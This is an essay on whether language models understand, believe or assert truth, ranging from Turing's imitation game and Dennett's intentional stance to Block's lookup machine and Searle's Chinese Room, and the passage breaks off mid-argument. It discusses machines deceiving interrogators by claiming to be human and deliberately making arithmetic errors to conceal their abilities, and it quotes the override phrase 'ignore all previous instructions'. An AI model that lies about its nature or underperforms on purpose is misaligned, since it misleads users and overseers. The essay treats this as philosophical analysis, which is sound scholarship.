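# Can Language Software Understand or Assert Truth? The Turing Test, the Chinese Room and Language Models

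## What it means to understand, to be true and to assert

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to answer questions. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on these models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether this software can grasp that a statement is true or false, or only sorts and continues text. The dispute is older than language models. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test of machine thought, and in 1980 the American philosopher John Searle described the Chinese Room, an imagined case in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese.

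Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and the screen shows "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The sentence is true. Does the software understand it? Does the software take it to be true? Does the software assert it, as a geography teacher does in class?

Understanding a sentence, taking it to be true and asserting it usually go together in conversation, but people can do some of these without the others. An actor who says on stage that Canberra is the capital of Australia understands the line and presumably believes it, but he is not telling anyone anything. A liar who says that the capital is Sydney understands his sentence and asserts it without taking it to be true. A press officer may read out a laboratory's finding, and answer for it afterwards, with only a dim idea of what it means. Someone who knows no Finnish can take a Finnish sentence to be true, without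 understanding it, because a trusted friend says it is. An argument that a chatbot lacks understanding therefore does not by itself settle whether it can make an assertion, and the same holds in the other direction.

### Propositions, syntax and semantics

When people take something to be true, they are accepting a proposition, which is what a sentence says. A proposition is true or false no matter who expresses it or in what words. "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "La capitale de l'Australie est Canberra" express the same proposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* recounts, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce pointed out that a proposition stays the same whether people affirm it, deny it, doubt it or ask whether it is true.

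Software can learn a form of words without gaining this freedom from wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned capitals only from lines of the form "The capital of … is". The researchers then gave it sixteen other openings and measured how often it produced the exact answer, averaged over eight training runs. The rate was 0.995 after "Indeed, the capital of … is", 0.039 after "…'s capital is", and zero after a bare "Capital of …:". The rate depended heavily on how many of the last tokens before the answer matched the training line, but a change of vocabulary also lowered it, to 0.359 for "The seat of government of … is". A person who had learned the proposition would manage all sixteen. Commercial chatbots, however, learn from text that states the same fact in countless ways, so the figures do not apply directly to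 them. The paper's title also describes the failure as one of retrieval, so the network may store the fact but be unable to retrieve it from an unfamiliar opening.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky illustrated the difference with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but nonsensical. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same syntax but different meanings, and a fact about Australia makes the first true and the second false.

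There is good evidence that language models handle syntax. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) survey tests that give a model an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet". To pass, the model must give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. They conclude that modern models respond to grammatical structure, including links between words far apart. The serious disagreement is about semantics.

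Part of that disagreement concerns how a thought or a row of letters can be about a city, a property philosophers call intentionality. The German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* identifies three theses in his account: mental states are directed towards things other than themselves; the objects of these states have a peculiar status, which he called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. Intentionality is different from intending to act, so a belief that Canberra is a capital has it even if the believer intends nothing. The object doesn't have to exist either, since a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, although Cleopatra can't kiss Caesar unless there is a Caesar. The third thesis raises a problem for software. If only minds have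 intentionality of their own, then the words of a chatbot without a mind are about Canberra only because people use and read them that way. Philosophers call this derived, as opposed to original, intentionality.

### Truth and falsehood, fact and fiction

Critics complain that chatbots cannot tell truth from falsehood, and that they cannot tell fact from fiction. These complaints differ, because fact-stating text and fiction can each contain both true and false sentences. An encyclopedia is fact-stating text because its purpose is to inform readers of how things are, whereas a novel is fiction.

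| | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| In an encyclopedia | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Canberra is the largest city in Australia. |
| In a Sherlock Holmes novel | London lies on the Thames. | Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. |

The false encyclopedia sentence comes from a real model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) shows two outputs about the Australian capital. A small model called Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct produced only the Canberra sentence. A model trained with the paper's method began with the same sentence, then added in the same even tone that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over three million inhabitants. In fact, Sydney is the largest city, and Canberra is inland in the south-east, with about half a million people.

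A program that recognised only the kind of text could tell the upper row of the table from the lower one. It could not tell the two encyclopedia sentences apart, since both have the vocabulary, tone and purpose of a reference work. Its sorting would provide some evidence of truth, because a sentence from an encyclopedia is more likely to be true than one from a novel. But it would have to treat every encyclopedia sentence as equally likely to be true. To distinguish Canberra's status as capital from its supposed size, the program would need something that varies with the facts about Canberra.

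Most accounts distinguish fiction from non-fiction by what the author is doing, or by how readers are supposed to respond to the work, rather than by whether it is true. The philosopher Nelson Goodman seems to have held that fiction is simply false writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019) gives the standard objection, which is that a physics textbook with mistakes in it would then be a work of fiction. Gregory Currie gives the opposite example of a historical novel that is still a novel even though its invented passages happen, unknown to its author, to match exactly what took place. Style isn't a reliable test either, since a novelist can add footnotes and an index, and a reporter can use a novelist's devices. In 1980 Janet Cooke published "Jimmy's World" in the *Washington Post* as reporting, though she had made up much of it. It is usually classified as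 false non-fiction because she meant readers to take it as fact, but at least one philosopher, Harry Deutsch, insists that it is fiction in disguise.

A sentence can also be true in a story but false in the world. *Telling the Tale* illustrates the puzzle with two questioners. A candidate in a general knowledge test who is asked "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street, true or false?" should answer "true". But a naive tourist near Baker Street station who asks whether it is true that Holmes lived there should be told that it is not, since Holmes is a fictional character. The usual explanation is that the quiz answer has an unspoken prefix, "In the Holmes stories". In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) analysed this prefix using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On his analysis, a claim is true in a story if it holds in the worlds where someone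 tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ least from our own. It is therefore true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, even if none of them mentions it, because human bodies in the closest such worlds are like ours. Lewis also offered a variant that measures closeness to the world as the community in which the story arose believed it to be.

"In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" is an ordinary truth about our world, and an encyclopedia can print it. If a chatbot says only "Holmes lives in Baker Street", its answer is right or wrong depending on what the user wanted to know.

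### Assertion

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. The grammatical form of a sentence is only a clue to whether a speaker is asserting it, as the German logician Gottlob Frege showed with conditionals. Someone who says "If Canberra is the capital, the parliament meets there" utters the words "Canberra is the capital" without asserting them, because the whole sentence can be true even if that part is false. Frege therefore separated the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with the content.

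People often add that an assertion "presents its content as true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this phrase is not enough on its own, because a guess also presents its content as true in some sense. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, gives a fuller definition with three conditions. The speaker utters words that have the proposition as their content, thereby presents the proposition as true, and commits to it. This commitment means that the speaker is open to criticism if the proposition proves false, and has to defend it when someone asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?"

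Marsili shows that a speaker can be obliged to give reasons for a claim without being open to blame if it is false, and vice versa. In a debating contest, a speaker may defend a thesis that everybody knows she rejects. She owes the audience reasons, but nobody may blame her if the thesis is false. A man who maliciously "guesses" that two absent colleagues are having an affair, knowing that they are not, can dismiss a demand for proof but still deserves blame. An honest guess that Canberra is the capital of Australia also falls short of assertion, because the guesser can answer "How do you know?" with "I don't, I'm guessing."

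The definition separates assertion from other things people do with declarative sentences. A child who recites a line of verse does not put its content forward as true. Someone who jokes that the capital of Australia is Bondi Beach has said something false, but a listener who corrects him has missed the joke. Jorge Luis Borges opens "The Lottery in Babylon" with a narrator who has been both proconsul and slave. Borges had been neither, but, as *Fictions that don't tell the truth* observes, nobody would call the opening a lie. Searle argues that an author of fiction only pretends to assert, without aiming to deceive. This explains why a novelist is not at fault for writing a false sentence. Pretence cannot be the whole account of fiction, because mimics also pretend, and because novels contain remarks that their authors seem to mean sincerely, such as the first line of *Anna Karenina*.

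The Canberra sentence on the screen has the form of an assertion, and most users treat it as one. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone or anything vouches for its truth in the way assertion requires. They also disagree about the norm that governs assertion in general, for example whether one must believe or know what one asserts.

### How a language model produces the sentence

The software begins by cutting the user's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. At each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into every vector some information from the other tokens, weighted by relevance. At the end the network gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given everything before it:

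P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so the answer grows from "The" to "The capital" and so on. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.03 (invented figures). These are probabilities of the next token, so we cannot simply read 0.90 as the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. Some of the remaining probability may go to "located" or "called", which could also continue the sentence and imply no doubt about the capital.

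The network learns its probabilities in stages that reward different things. The first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This rewards predicting the text correctly, whether or not the text is true. Training on a careless web page that gives Australia's capital as Sydney raises the probability of "Sydney", just as training on an accurate page raises that of "Canberra". The model comes to favour Canberra because accurate pages are more common, but it will favour a mistake that appears in print more often than the truth. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions.

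Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot, and it can reward correctness to a degree that depends on the method. Developers usually start with sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. This step rewards the model for making the sample answers more likely, so it rewards accuracy only if the people who prepared those answers got them right. Next, human raters rank alternative answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Developers include honesty among the standards for this step, but a rater who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney will push the model towards the wrong answer.

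Other methods check facts more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a score strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to them. *FARCA* (2026) describes a version with factual supervision, which breaks answers into "atomic facts", items close to what philosophers mean by propositions. One example sentence calls Beijing the capital of the United States and Tiananmen one of Beijing's best-known landmarks. The first claim is false and the second is true, so the method can score them differently. The sentence "Therefore, we can conclude that this reasoning is correct" yields no atomic facts. Not all reinforcement learning includes such checks. The paragraph about a Canberra on the northern coast came from a model trained by the method in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, which, as its title indicates, uses no labelled answers. One example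 does not establish how often that method leads to errors, but it shows that a model can still produce falsehoods in a fluent encyclopedic style after post-training.

Many chatbots can also look things up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds the model's input, calls external tools such as a web browser and passes the results back. Such a search changes the text that the model has to continue. It normally leaves the weights unchanged, so it rewards nothing. With an accurate page about Canberra in its input, the model is more likely to produce the right name.

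In *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'*, the computer scientist Peter Van Roy (2023) argued that a language model combines texts by syntactic similarity, that judging truth requires a model of the world, and that language models have none. The second claim is plausible, but the third does not follow from the training method alone. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing except predict tokens. This inference overlooks post-training and confuses the training objective with what the network has learned to do to meet it. Finding out whether a network has developed something that tracks the facts requires testing the trained network.

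### The positions and the disputed questions

Five positions dominate the argument. Turing treats conversation that could pass for a person's as good evidence of thought. Searle holds that running a program is not enough for meaning, however good the conversation. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whatever material plays that role, so on their view a running system could understand. Other philosophers and linguists hold that meaning requires either grounding, which is a link from words to the world, or a speaker's intentions behind the words. The fifth position is that a speaker must be accountable for error to grasp truth, and that happening to produce true sentences is not enough.

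The positions differ on three questions about present-day models. The first is whether a chatbot's statement is an assertion. The second is whether models represent truth internally, which researchers investigate by training simple classifiers, known as probes, on a network's internal activity. The third is whether models' answers distinguish between what is true, what somebody believes and what is true only in a story.

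## Turing's view: conversation is good evidence of thought

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would need definitions of "machine" and "think". If those had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he considers absurd. He replaces the question with a game because people can play a game and count the results.

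### The imitation game

The players are a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with the other two to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead him. If asked about his hair, he may claim that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but when she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same thing. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a man. Most modern versions, called the Turing test, also set a machine against a person, and both claim to be the person.

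Turing had not always insisted on conversation. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces a restricted form of the test to a report Turing wrote in 1948. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, recounts that Turing was content with chess as a testing ground until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess follows fixed rules. They wanted to see a machine master language.

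Typed messages hide looks and voice while allowing questions on almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. The interrogator also sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column would produce this error. Turing does not comment on it, but elsewhere in the paper he expects a machine playing the game to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

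Turing admits that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man who pretended to be a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way so unlike ours that it could not pass for a person. Failing the game therefore doesn't show that a machine cannot think. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes this as one of the most common criticisms of the test, but Turing concedes it in advance. His argument requires only that playing well is good reason to credit a machine with thought.

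Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The 70 per cent figure was a prediction about the year 2000, not a pass mark. He also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves points out that Turing admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and that real support would have to come from waiting and then doing the experiment.

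### The sonnet examination and the polite convention

Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing calls this the argument from consciousness. He replies that, if we take it strictly, we can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. But then we could be sure that another man thinks only by being that man, and each of us would have grounds to believe only in his own mind. Turing observes that people avoid this dispute by keeping to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

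The comparison shows that Jefferson demanded too much, but we do not rely on conversation alone to judge that other people think. We also know that they have brains like ours, grew up as we did and flinch when burned. A critic can therefore extend the convention that others think to every human being, but not to a machine that produces only words. Turing would presumably answer that none of this evidence comes through a teleprinter, and that people who correspond with strangers seldom doubt that the strangers think.

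Turing strengthens the case with the example of an oral examination, which he notes teachers use to find out whether a pupil really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner suggests "a spring day", and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, but the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks whether Mr Pickwick, Dickens's jolly character, reminds the witness of Christmas. The witness agrees that he does, in a way, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, rather than a special one like Christmas.

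Each question depends on the previous answer, so the examination is hard to prepare for. The witness has to count syllables, then consider how the person addressed would take a comparison, then notice that the examiner has switched from winter days in general to an unusual one. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing takes the phrase to cover something like a switch that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and he doubts that Jefferson would apply it to a machine that could sustain answers this good. This version of the test has no human rival, and the machine doesn't have to claim to be a person.

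### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave Turing's view its best-known later form. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he regards treating conversation as evidence of thought as "just scientific", because thinking, whatever it is, ought to have effects that we can observe, if only indirectly. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which lets everyone see whether the ball went in. Many readers instead take Turing to be a behaviourist, someone who holds that thinking is just behaving in certain ways.

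In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) Dennett went further and gave an account of what it is to have a belief. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move could trace the currents in the circuits, or study the code and assume that it works as designed. It is far quicker to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and has noticed the threat to its queen, and to predict that it will move the queen. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. On his account, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He denied that anything more has to be present inside the system for the beliefs to be real.

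Turing treats good conversation as evidence of thought, whereas Dennett holds that reliably predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it makes it correct to say the system has beliefs. Critics reply that Dennett's standard is too easy to meet, since we can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing it believes the room is cold. Dennett accepted that very simple devices can count as having beliefs, and held that thermostats differ from people in degree.

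The standard is stricter for a claim about a particular fact. If a chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a person who attributes that belief to it should be able to predict what it does in many situations. It should name Canberra when the question is worded in an unfamiliar way, correct a user who writes "Sydney", and send a visitor who wants to see the national parliament to the right city. The model that could give a capital after one opening phrase but not after most others would fail, because anyone who credited it with the belief would usually predict wrongly. Dennett's predictor starts by attributing the beliefs that a system ought to have in its circumstances, which are mostly true, and allows for error where the system has had poor information. This method would not work on a system whose answers bore no relation to the facts.

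### Playing the game with language models

Programs could fool some people long before they could hold a real conversation. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, which followed simple rules to turn a user's sentences into questions, like a psychotherapist. Some users believed it understood them, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. From the early 1990s, judges chatted with similar programs in a yearly contest, the Loebner Prize. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, attributed the programs' success largely to people's readiness to read meaning into nonsense. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had persuaded a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which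 excused its ignorance and poor English. Critics rejected the claim, partly for that reason and partly because the organisers had treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

The evidence for language models is much better. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, preprint 2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games.

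The researchers tested some models with two kinds of instruction. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. The longer one added a persona, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human, so a rate of 50 per cent means people did no better than guessing.

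| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they chose the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen then ran a third study with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the persona. Interrogators took it for the human in 59 per cent of games. Llama's rate stayed at 56 per cent and ELIZA's fell to 17 per cent. Turing's forecast amounts to at least 30 per cent wrong choices after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and Llama exceeded that figure even without the persona,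 about 25 years later than he predicted.

These results show that people cannot reliably pick out a suitably instructed model in a short chat. They are weaker evidence about thought, because the persona raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the network or its knowledge. In the undergraduate group, the same network clearly failed without the persona and clearly passed with it. The persona changed the style of the replies, and many interrogators were judging style. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their choices by mentioning style, such as a typing error, and those who judged a witness human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, or, more exactly, how well a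 witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being.

A machine may also pass because its judges are poor. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) summarises an argument by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford from 1995: when a machine passes, we can't tell whether it was intelligent or the interrogator failed to ask informative questions. Communications of the ACM reports the computer scientist Wendy Hall's view that Turing overestimated human beings, who are very easy to fool. Gonçalves answers by citing Turing's 1948 remark that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Turing was therefore not naive about judges, but a machine could still pass because of poor judging. Not all the mistaken judges in the 2026 study were credulous. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic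 or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, presents the resulting puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. Anyone who accepts Jones and Bergen's result but denies that the models think must reject the first claim.

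### Block's lookup machine

The American philosopher Ned Block had already argued against that claim in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length and store them all in a machine. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next reply in it. Its answers would be as good as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own, since it only finds entries and copies them out. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

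We can estimate the size of the store. The machine needs one reply for each series of messages that a judge might send. If *m* is the number of messages a judge could sensibly type at each turn, and *k* is the number of turns, the machine needs

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ replies, which is roughly *m*ᵏ.

Suppose a message has ten words and the judge has ten sensible choices for each, so *m* is 10¹⁰. A typical five-minute conversation in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator, which gives 10⁴⁰ replies. The fifteen-minute conversations had about eleven messages from the interrogator, which gives 10¹¹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even these estimates are low, because judges can also type nonsense, which was among the tactics of the study's most accurate interrogators. The study allowed 300 characters a message, and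 with only 26 letters and a space there are about 10⁴²⁹ ways to fill them.

Defenders of the test reply that no such machine could exist. This reply can support the claim that conversation is good evidence of thought, but it cannot save a definition of thinking as the capacity to converse well. A definition has to hold for every possible case, so one imaginable machine that converses well without thinking refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine, as Block himself pointed out. Dennett's account of belief faces the same objection, because people could predict the lookup machine's behavior by attributing beliefs to it. Evidence does not have to hold for every imaginable case. A banknote remains good evidence of payment even if someone can imagine a perfect forgery that would take more paper than the Earth could supply. Similarly, if every machine that could actually exist must do something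 more like thinking to pass the test, then passing is good evidence of thought, which is all that Turing's view requires.

Block's example still shows that this evidence depends on an assumption about what happens inside the machine. A good conversation impresses us because we assume that nobody prepared the answers. Turing made the same assumption when he distinguished the sonnet examination from a recording with a switch.

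Language models are not lookup machines. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. At sixteen binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, which is several thousand times the capacity Turing forecast but far too few to store 10⁴⁰ replies. Models do memorise some passages that recur in their training text, but they cannot have stored a reply for every conversation they handle, so they have to work out most replies from patterns that hold across many texts. Block's particular reason for denying that they think therefore does not apply, though it is still an open question whether the patterns concern the world or only how people write about it.

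### Denning's objection from the body

A more recent critic, the American computer scientist Peter Denning, thinks that typed conversation leaves out the body. In *Turing's Mistake*, a book covered in the news in July 2026, Denning (2027) blames Turing for two assumptions. According to Taylor & Francis' announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Turing assumed that intelligence can exist without a body, and so in software, and that an imitation game can confirm that it is present.

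Denning's argument is about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot tell a beginner how to play beautifully. Computers need data and instructions in coded form, and Denning argues that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, but Denning judges that they still did not capture the common sense an expert relies on.

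Cyc is good evidence that hand-written facts are not enough. It has less bearing on language models, which learn from examples instead of hand-written facts. Denning expects neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read. If so, a machine can acquire knowledge that nobody has put into words, and Denning needs a separate argument that it cannot acquire human tacit knowledge. His argument is that words only represent meanings, which depend on the experience of people with bodies. To address a similar concern, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a robotic version of the test, in which the machine must act in the world as well as talk. Denning also predicts that larger language models will never reach the goal of the Turing test, which he describes as thought indistinguishable from human thought. Passing the test in a fifteen-minute chat therefore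 does not prove him wrong.

### Does the game reward falsehood?

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study asked witnesses directly whether they were human in 19 per cent of games. A machine that falsely answers "yes" gets the same credit as a person who answers truthfully, if the interrogator believes it. A machine that truthfully answered "no" would lose. Jones has called the test a "game about lying for the models" (quoted in Rao, 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test*). *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, adds that the test also discourages highly intelligent behaviour, since a machine that seems too clever gives itself away. Turing's example of a witness who gives a wrong total illustrates both the deception and the hiding of intelligence.

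A high score on the Turing test is no evidence that a machine has any regard for truth. The interrogator cannot check whether a witness really had toast for breakfast, so a witness that makes up an answer does as well as one that tells the truth.

A machine could deceive an interrogator without knowing the truth. One that worked out 105,721 and then dropped a carry would have had the right answer first. But a language model could produce the same wrong total, and so the same transcript, by predicting what a hurried person would type, without ever computing the correct one.

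Turing explains how a machine can be wrong by distinguishing errors of functioning, in which a part breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine types a false proposition. A machine in perfect working order can make an error of conclusion, for example by generalising from past cases to one that turns out differently. Turing adds that such errors arise only when some meaning is attached to the machine's output. He doesn't require the machine to attach the meaning itself. Readers could do it, and Searle's Chinese Room argument relies on that possibility.

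Defenders of the test can answer that its rules allow deception. The interrogator knows that one witness is a machine and that it will claim to be human, much as a poker player expects bluffs. In Turing's original version, the man also deceives the interrogator, and nobody concludes that he cannot think or that he is dishonest outside the game. This reply is fair with respect to thought, because a liar has to understand what he says. The objection shows only that the test does not measure honesty.

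Gonçalves argues that Turing never wanted trickery. He blames Weizenbaum for turning a question about what machines could learn into one about how easily people are misled. In a 1951 lecture, Turing warned that arranging a machine's education to build in an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Gonçalves infers that a machine designed specifically to pass does not qualify. That reading is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. It would also cast doubt on the 2026 result, since Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that a language model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI.

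Other defenders would make the test harder. Marcus, a critic of the test, doubts in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a model could fool a trained judge. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for correct choices. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a wager in 2002 that specifies two-hour interviews. Turing, however, wanted judges who were not experts on machines. Gonçalves gives two reasons: experts tend to stop seeing intelligence in anything whose workings they can explain, and a change in ordinary people's opinion would mark a change in society.

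Giving interrogators more time and expertise would make a pass more impressive, but not necessarily better evidence of understanding. The most accurate interrogators in the 2026 study typed nonsense and used messages such as "ignore all previous instructions", which are meant to make a model abandon its role. An expert using these tactics may identify a machine without learning anything about its grasp of a subject. A long examination like Turing's sonnet example, with no human competitor and no need for the machine to pretend to be human, would be more informative. False answers would then count against the machine, as they do against a student. An examiner who knows Australia could ask a chatbot where Canberra is, have it describe the drive from there to Sydney, and object to a correct answer to see whether it can give a reason for standing by it.

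## Searle's view: running a program is not enough for meaning

Block's lookup machine suggests that a process with no intelligence can produce good conversation, but a more sophisticated program might still understand. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program could produce understanding just by running. On his view, a chatbot could pass even the hardest oral examination about Australia without understanding any of its answers or taking them to be true.

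### Schank's programs and strong AI

Searle's target was a group of programs that the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer no when asked. In another story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people answer yes. Schank's programs could give similar answers because they contained a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

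Some researchers concluded that the machine understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle called their position strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind, as meteorologists use computers to study the weather. He added that Schank was not necessarily committed to the strong view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Schank did write that his program SAM understood stories, but he meant that it could build a linked causal chain representing what took place. A program could build such a chain without knowing what a hamburger is.

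### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first, and then a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and they call what he hands back answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

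The same people give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To someone outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he understands the English story. He knows that it is about a restaurant, and he works out that a man who storms out over a burnt hamburger has probably not eaten it. When he answers in Chinese, he knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, or even that anyone is asking him a question.

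He also has no view about whether his Chinese answers are true. Suppose a misprint in the rules led him to hand out the characters for "Yes, he ate it" after the story of the burnt hamburger. A Chinese reader would see a false answer, but the man would have followed his instructions and could not notice the error. It would be an error of conclusion in Turing's sense, which exists only because readers attach a meaning to the characters. The man could not lie in Chinese either, because a liar has to know what he is saying. Searle likewise thought that a computer that prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that "4" means 4.

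Before Searle, Turing had described a person doing a machine's work. His 1948 "paper machine" was a person who followed written instructions for choosing chess moves and need not know how to play chess. Searle also asked what the work is like for that person. He recommended testing any theory of the mind by imagining that your own mind works as the theory describes and checking whether you would have the mental states the theory predicts.

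### The narrow argument

The Chinese Room supports two arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the narrower one as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by showing that something false follows from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
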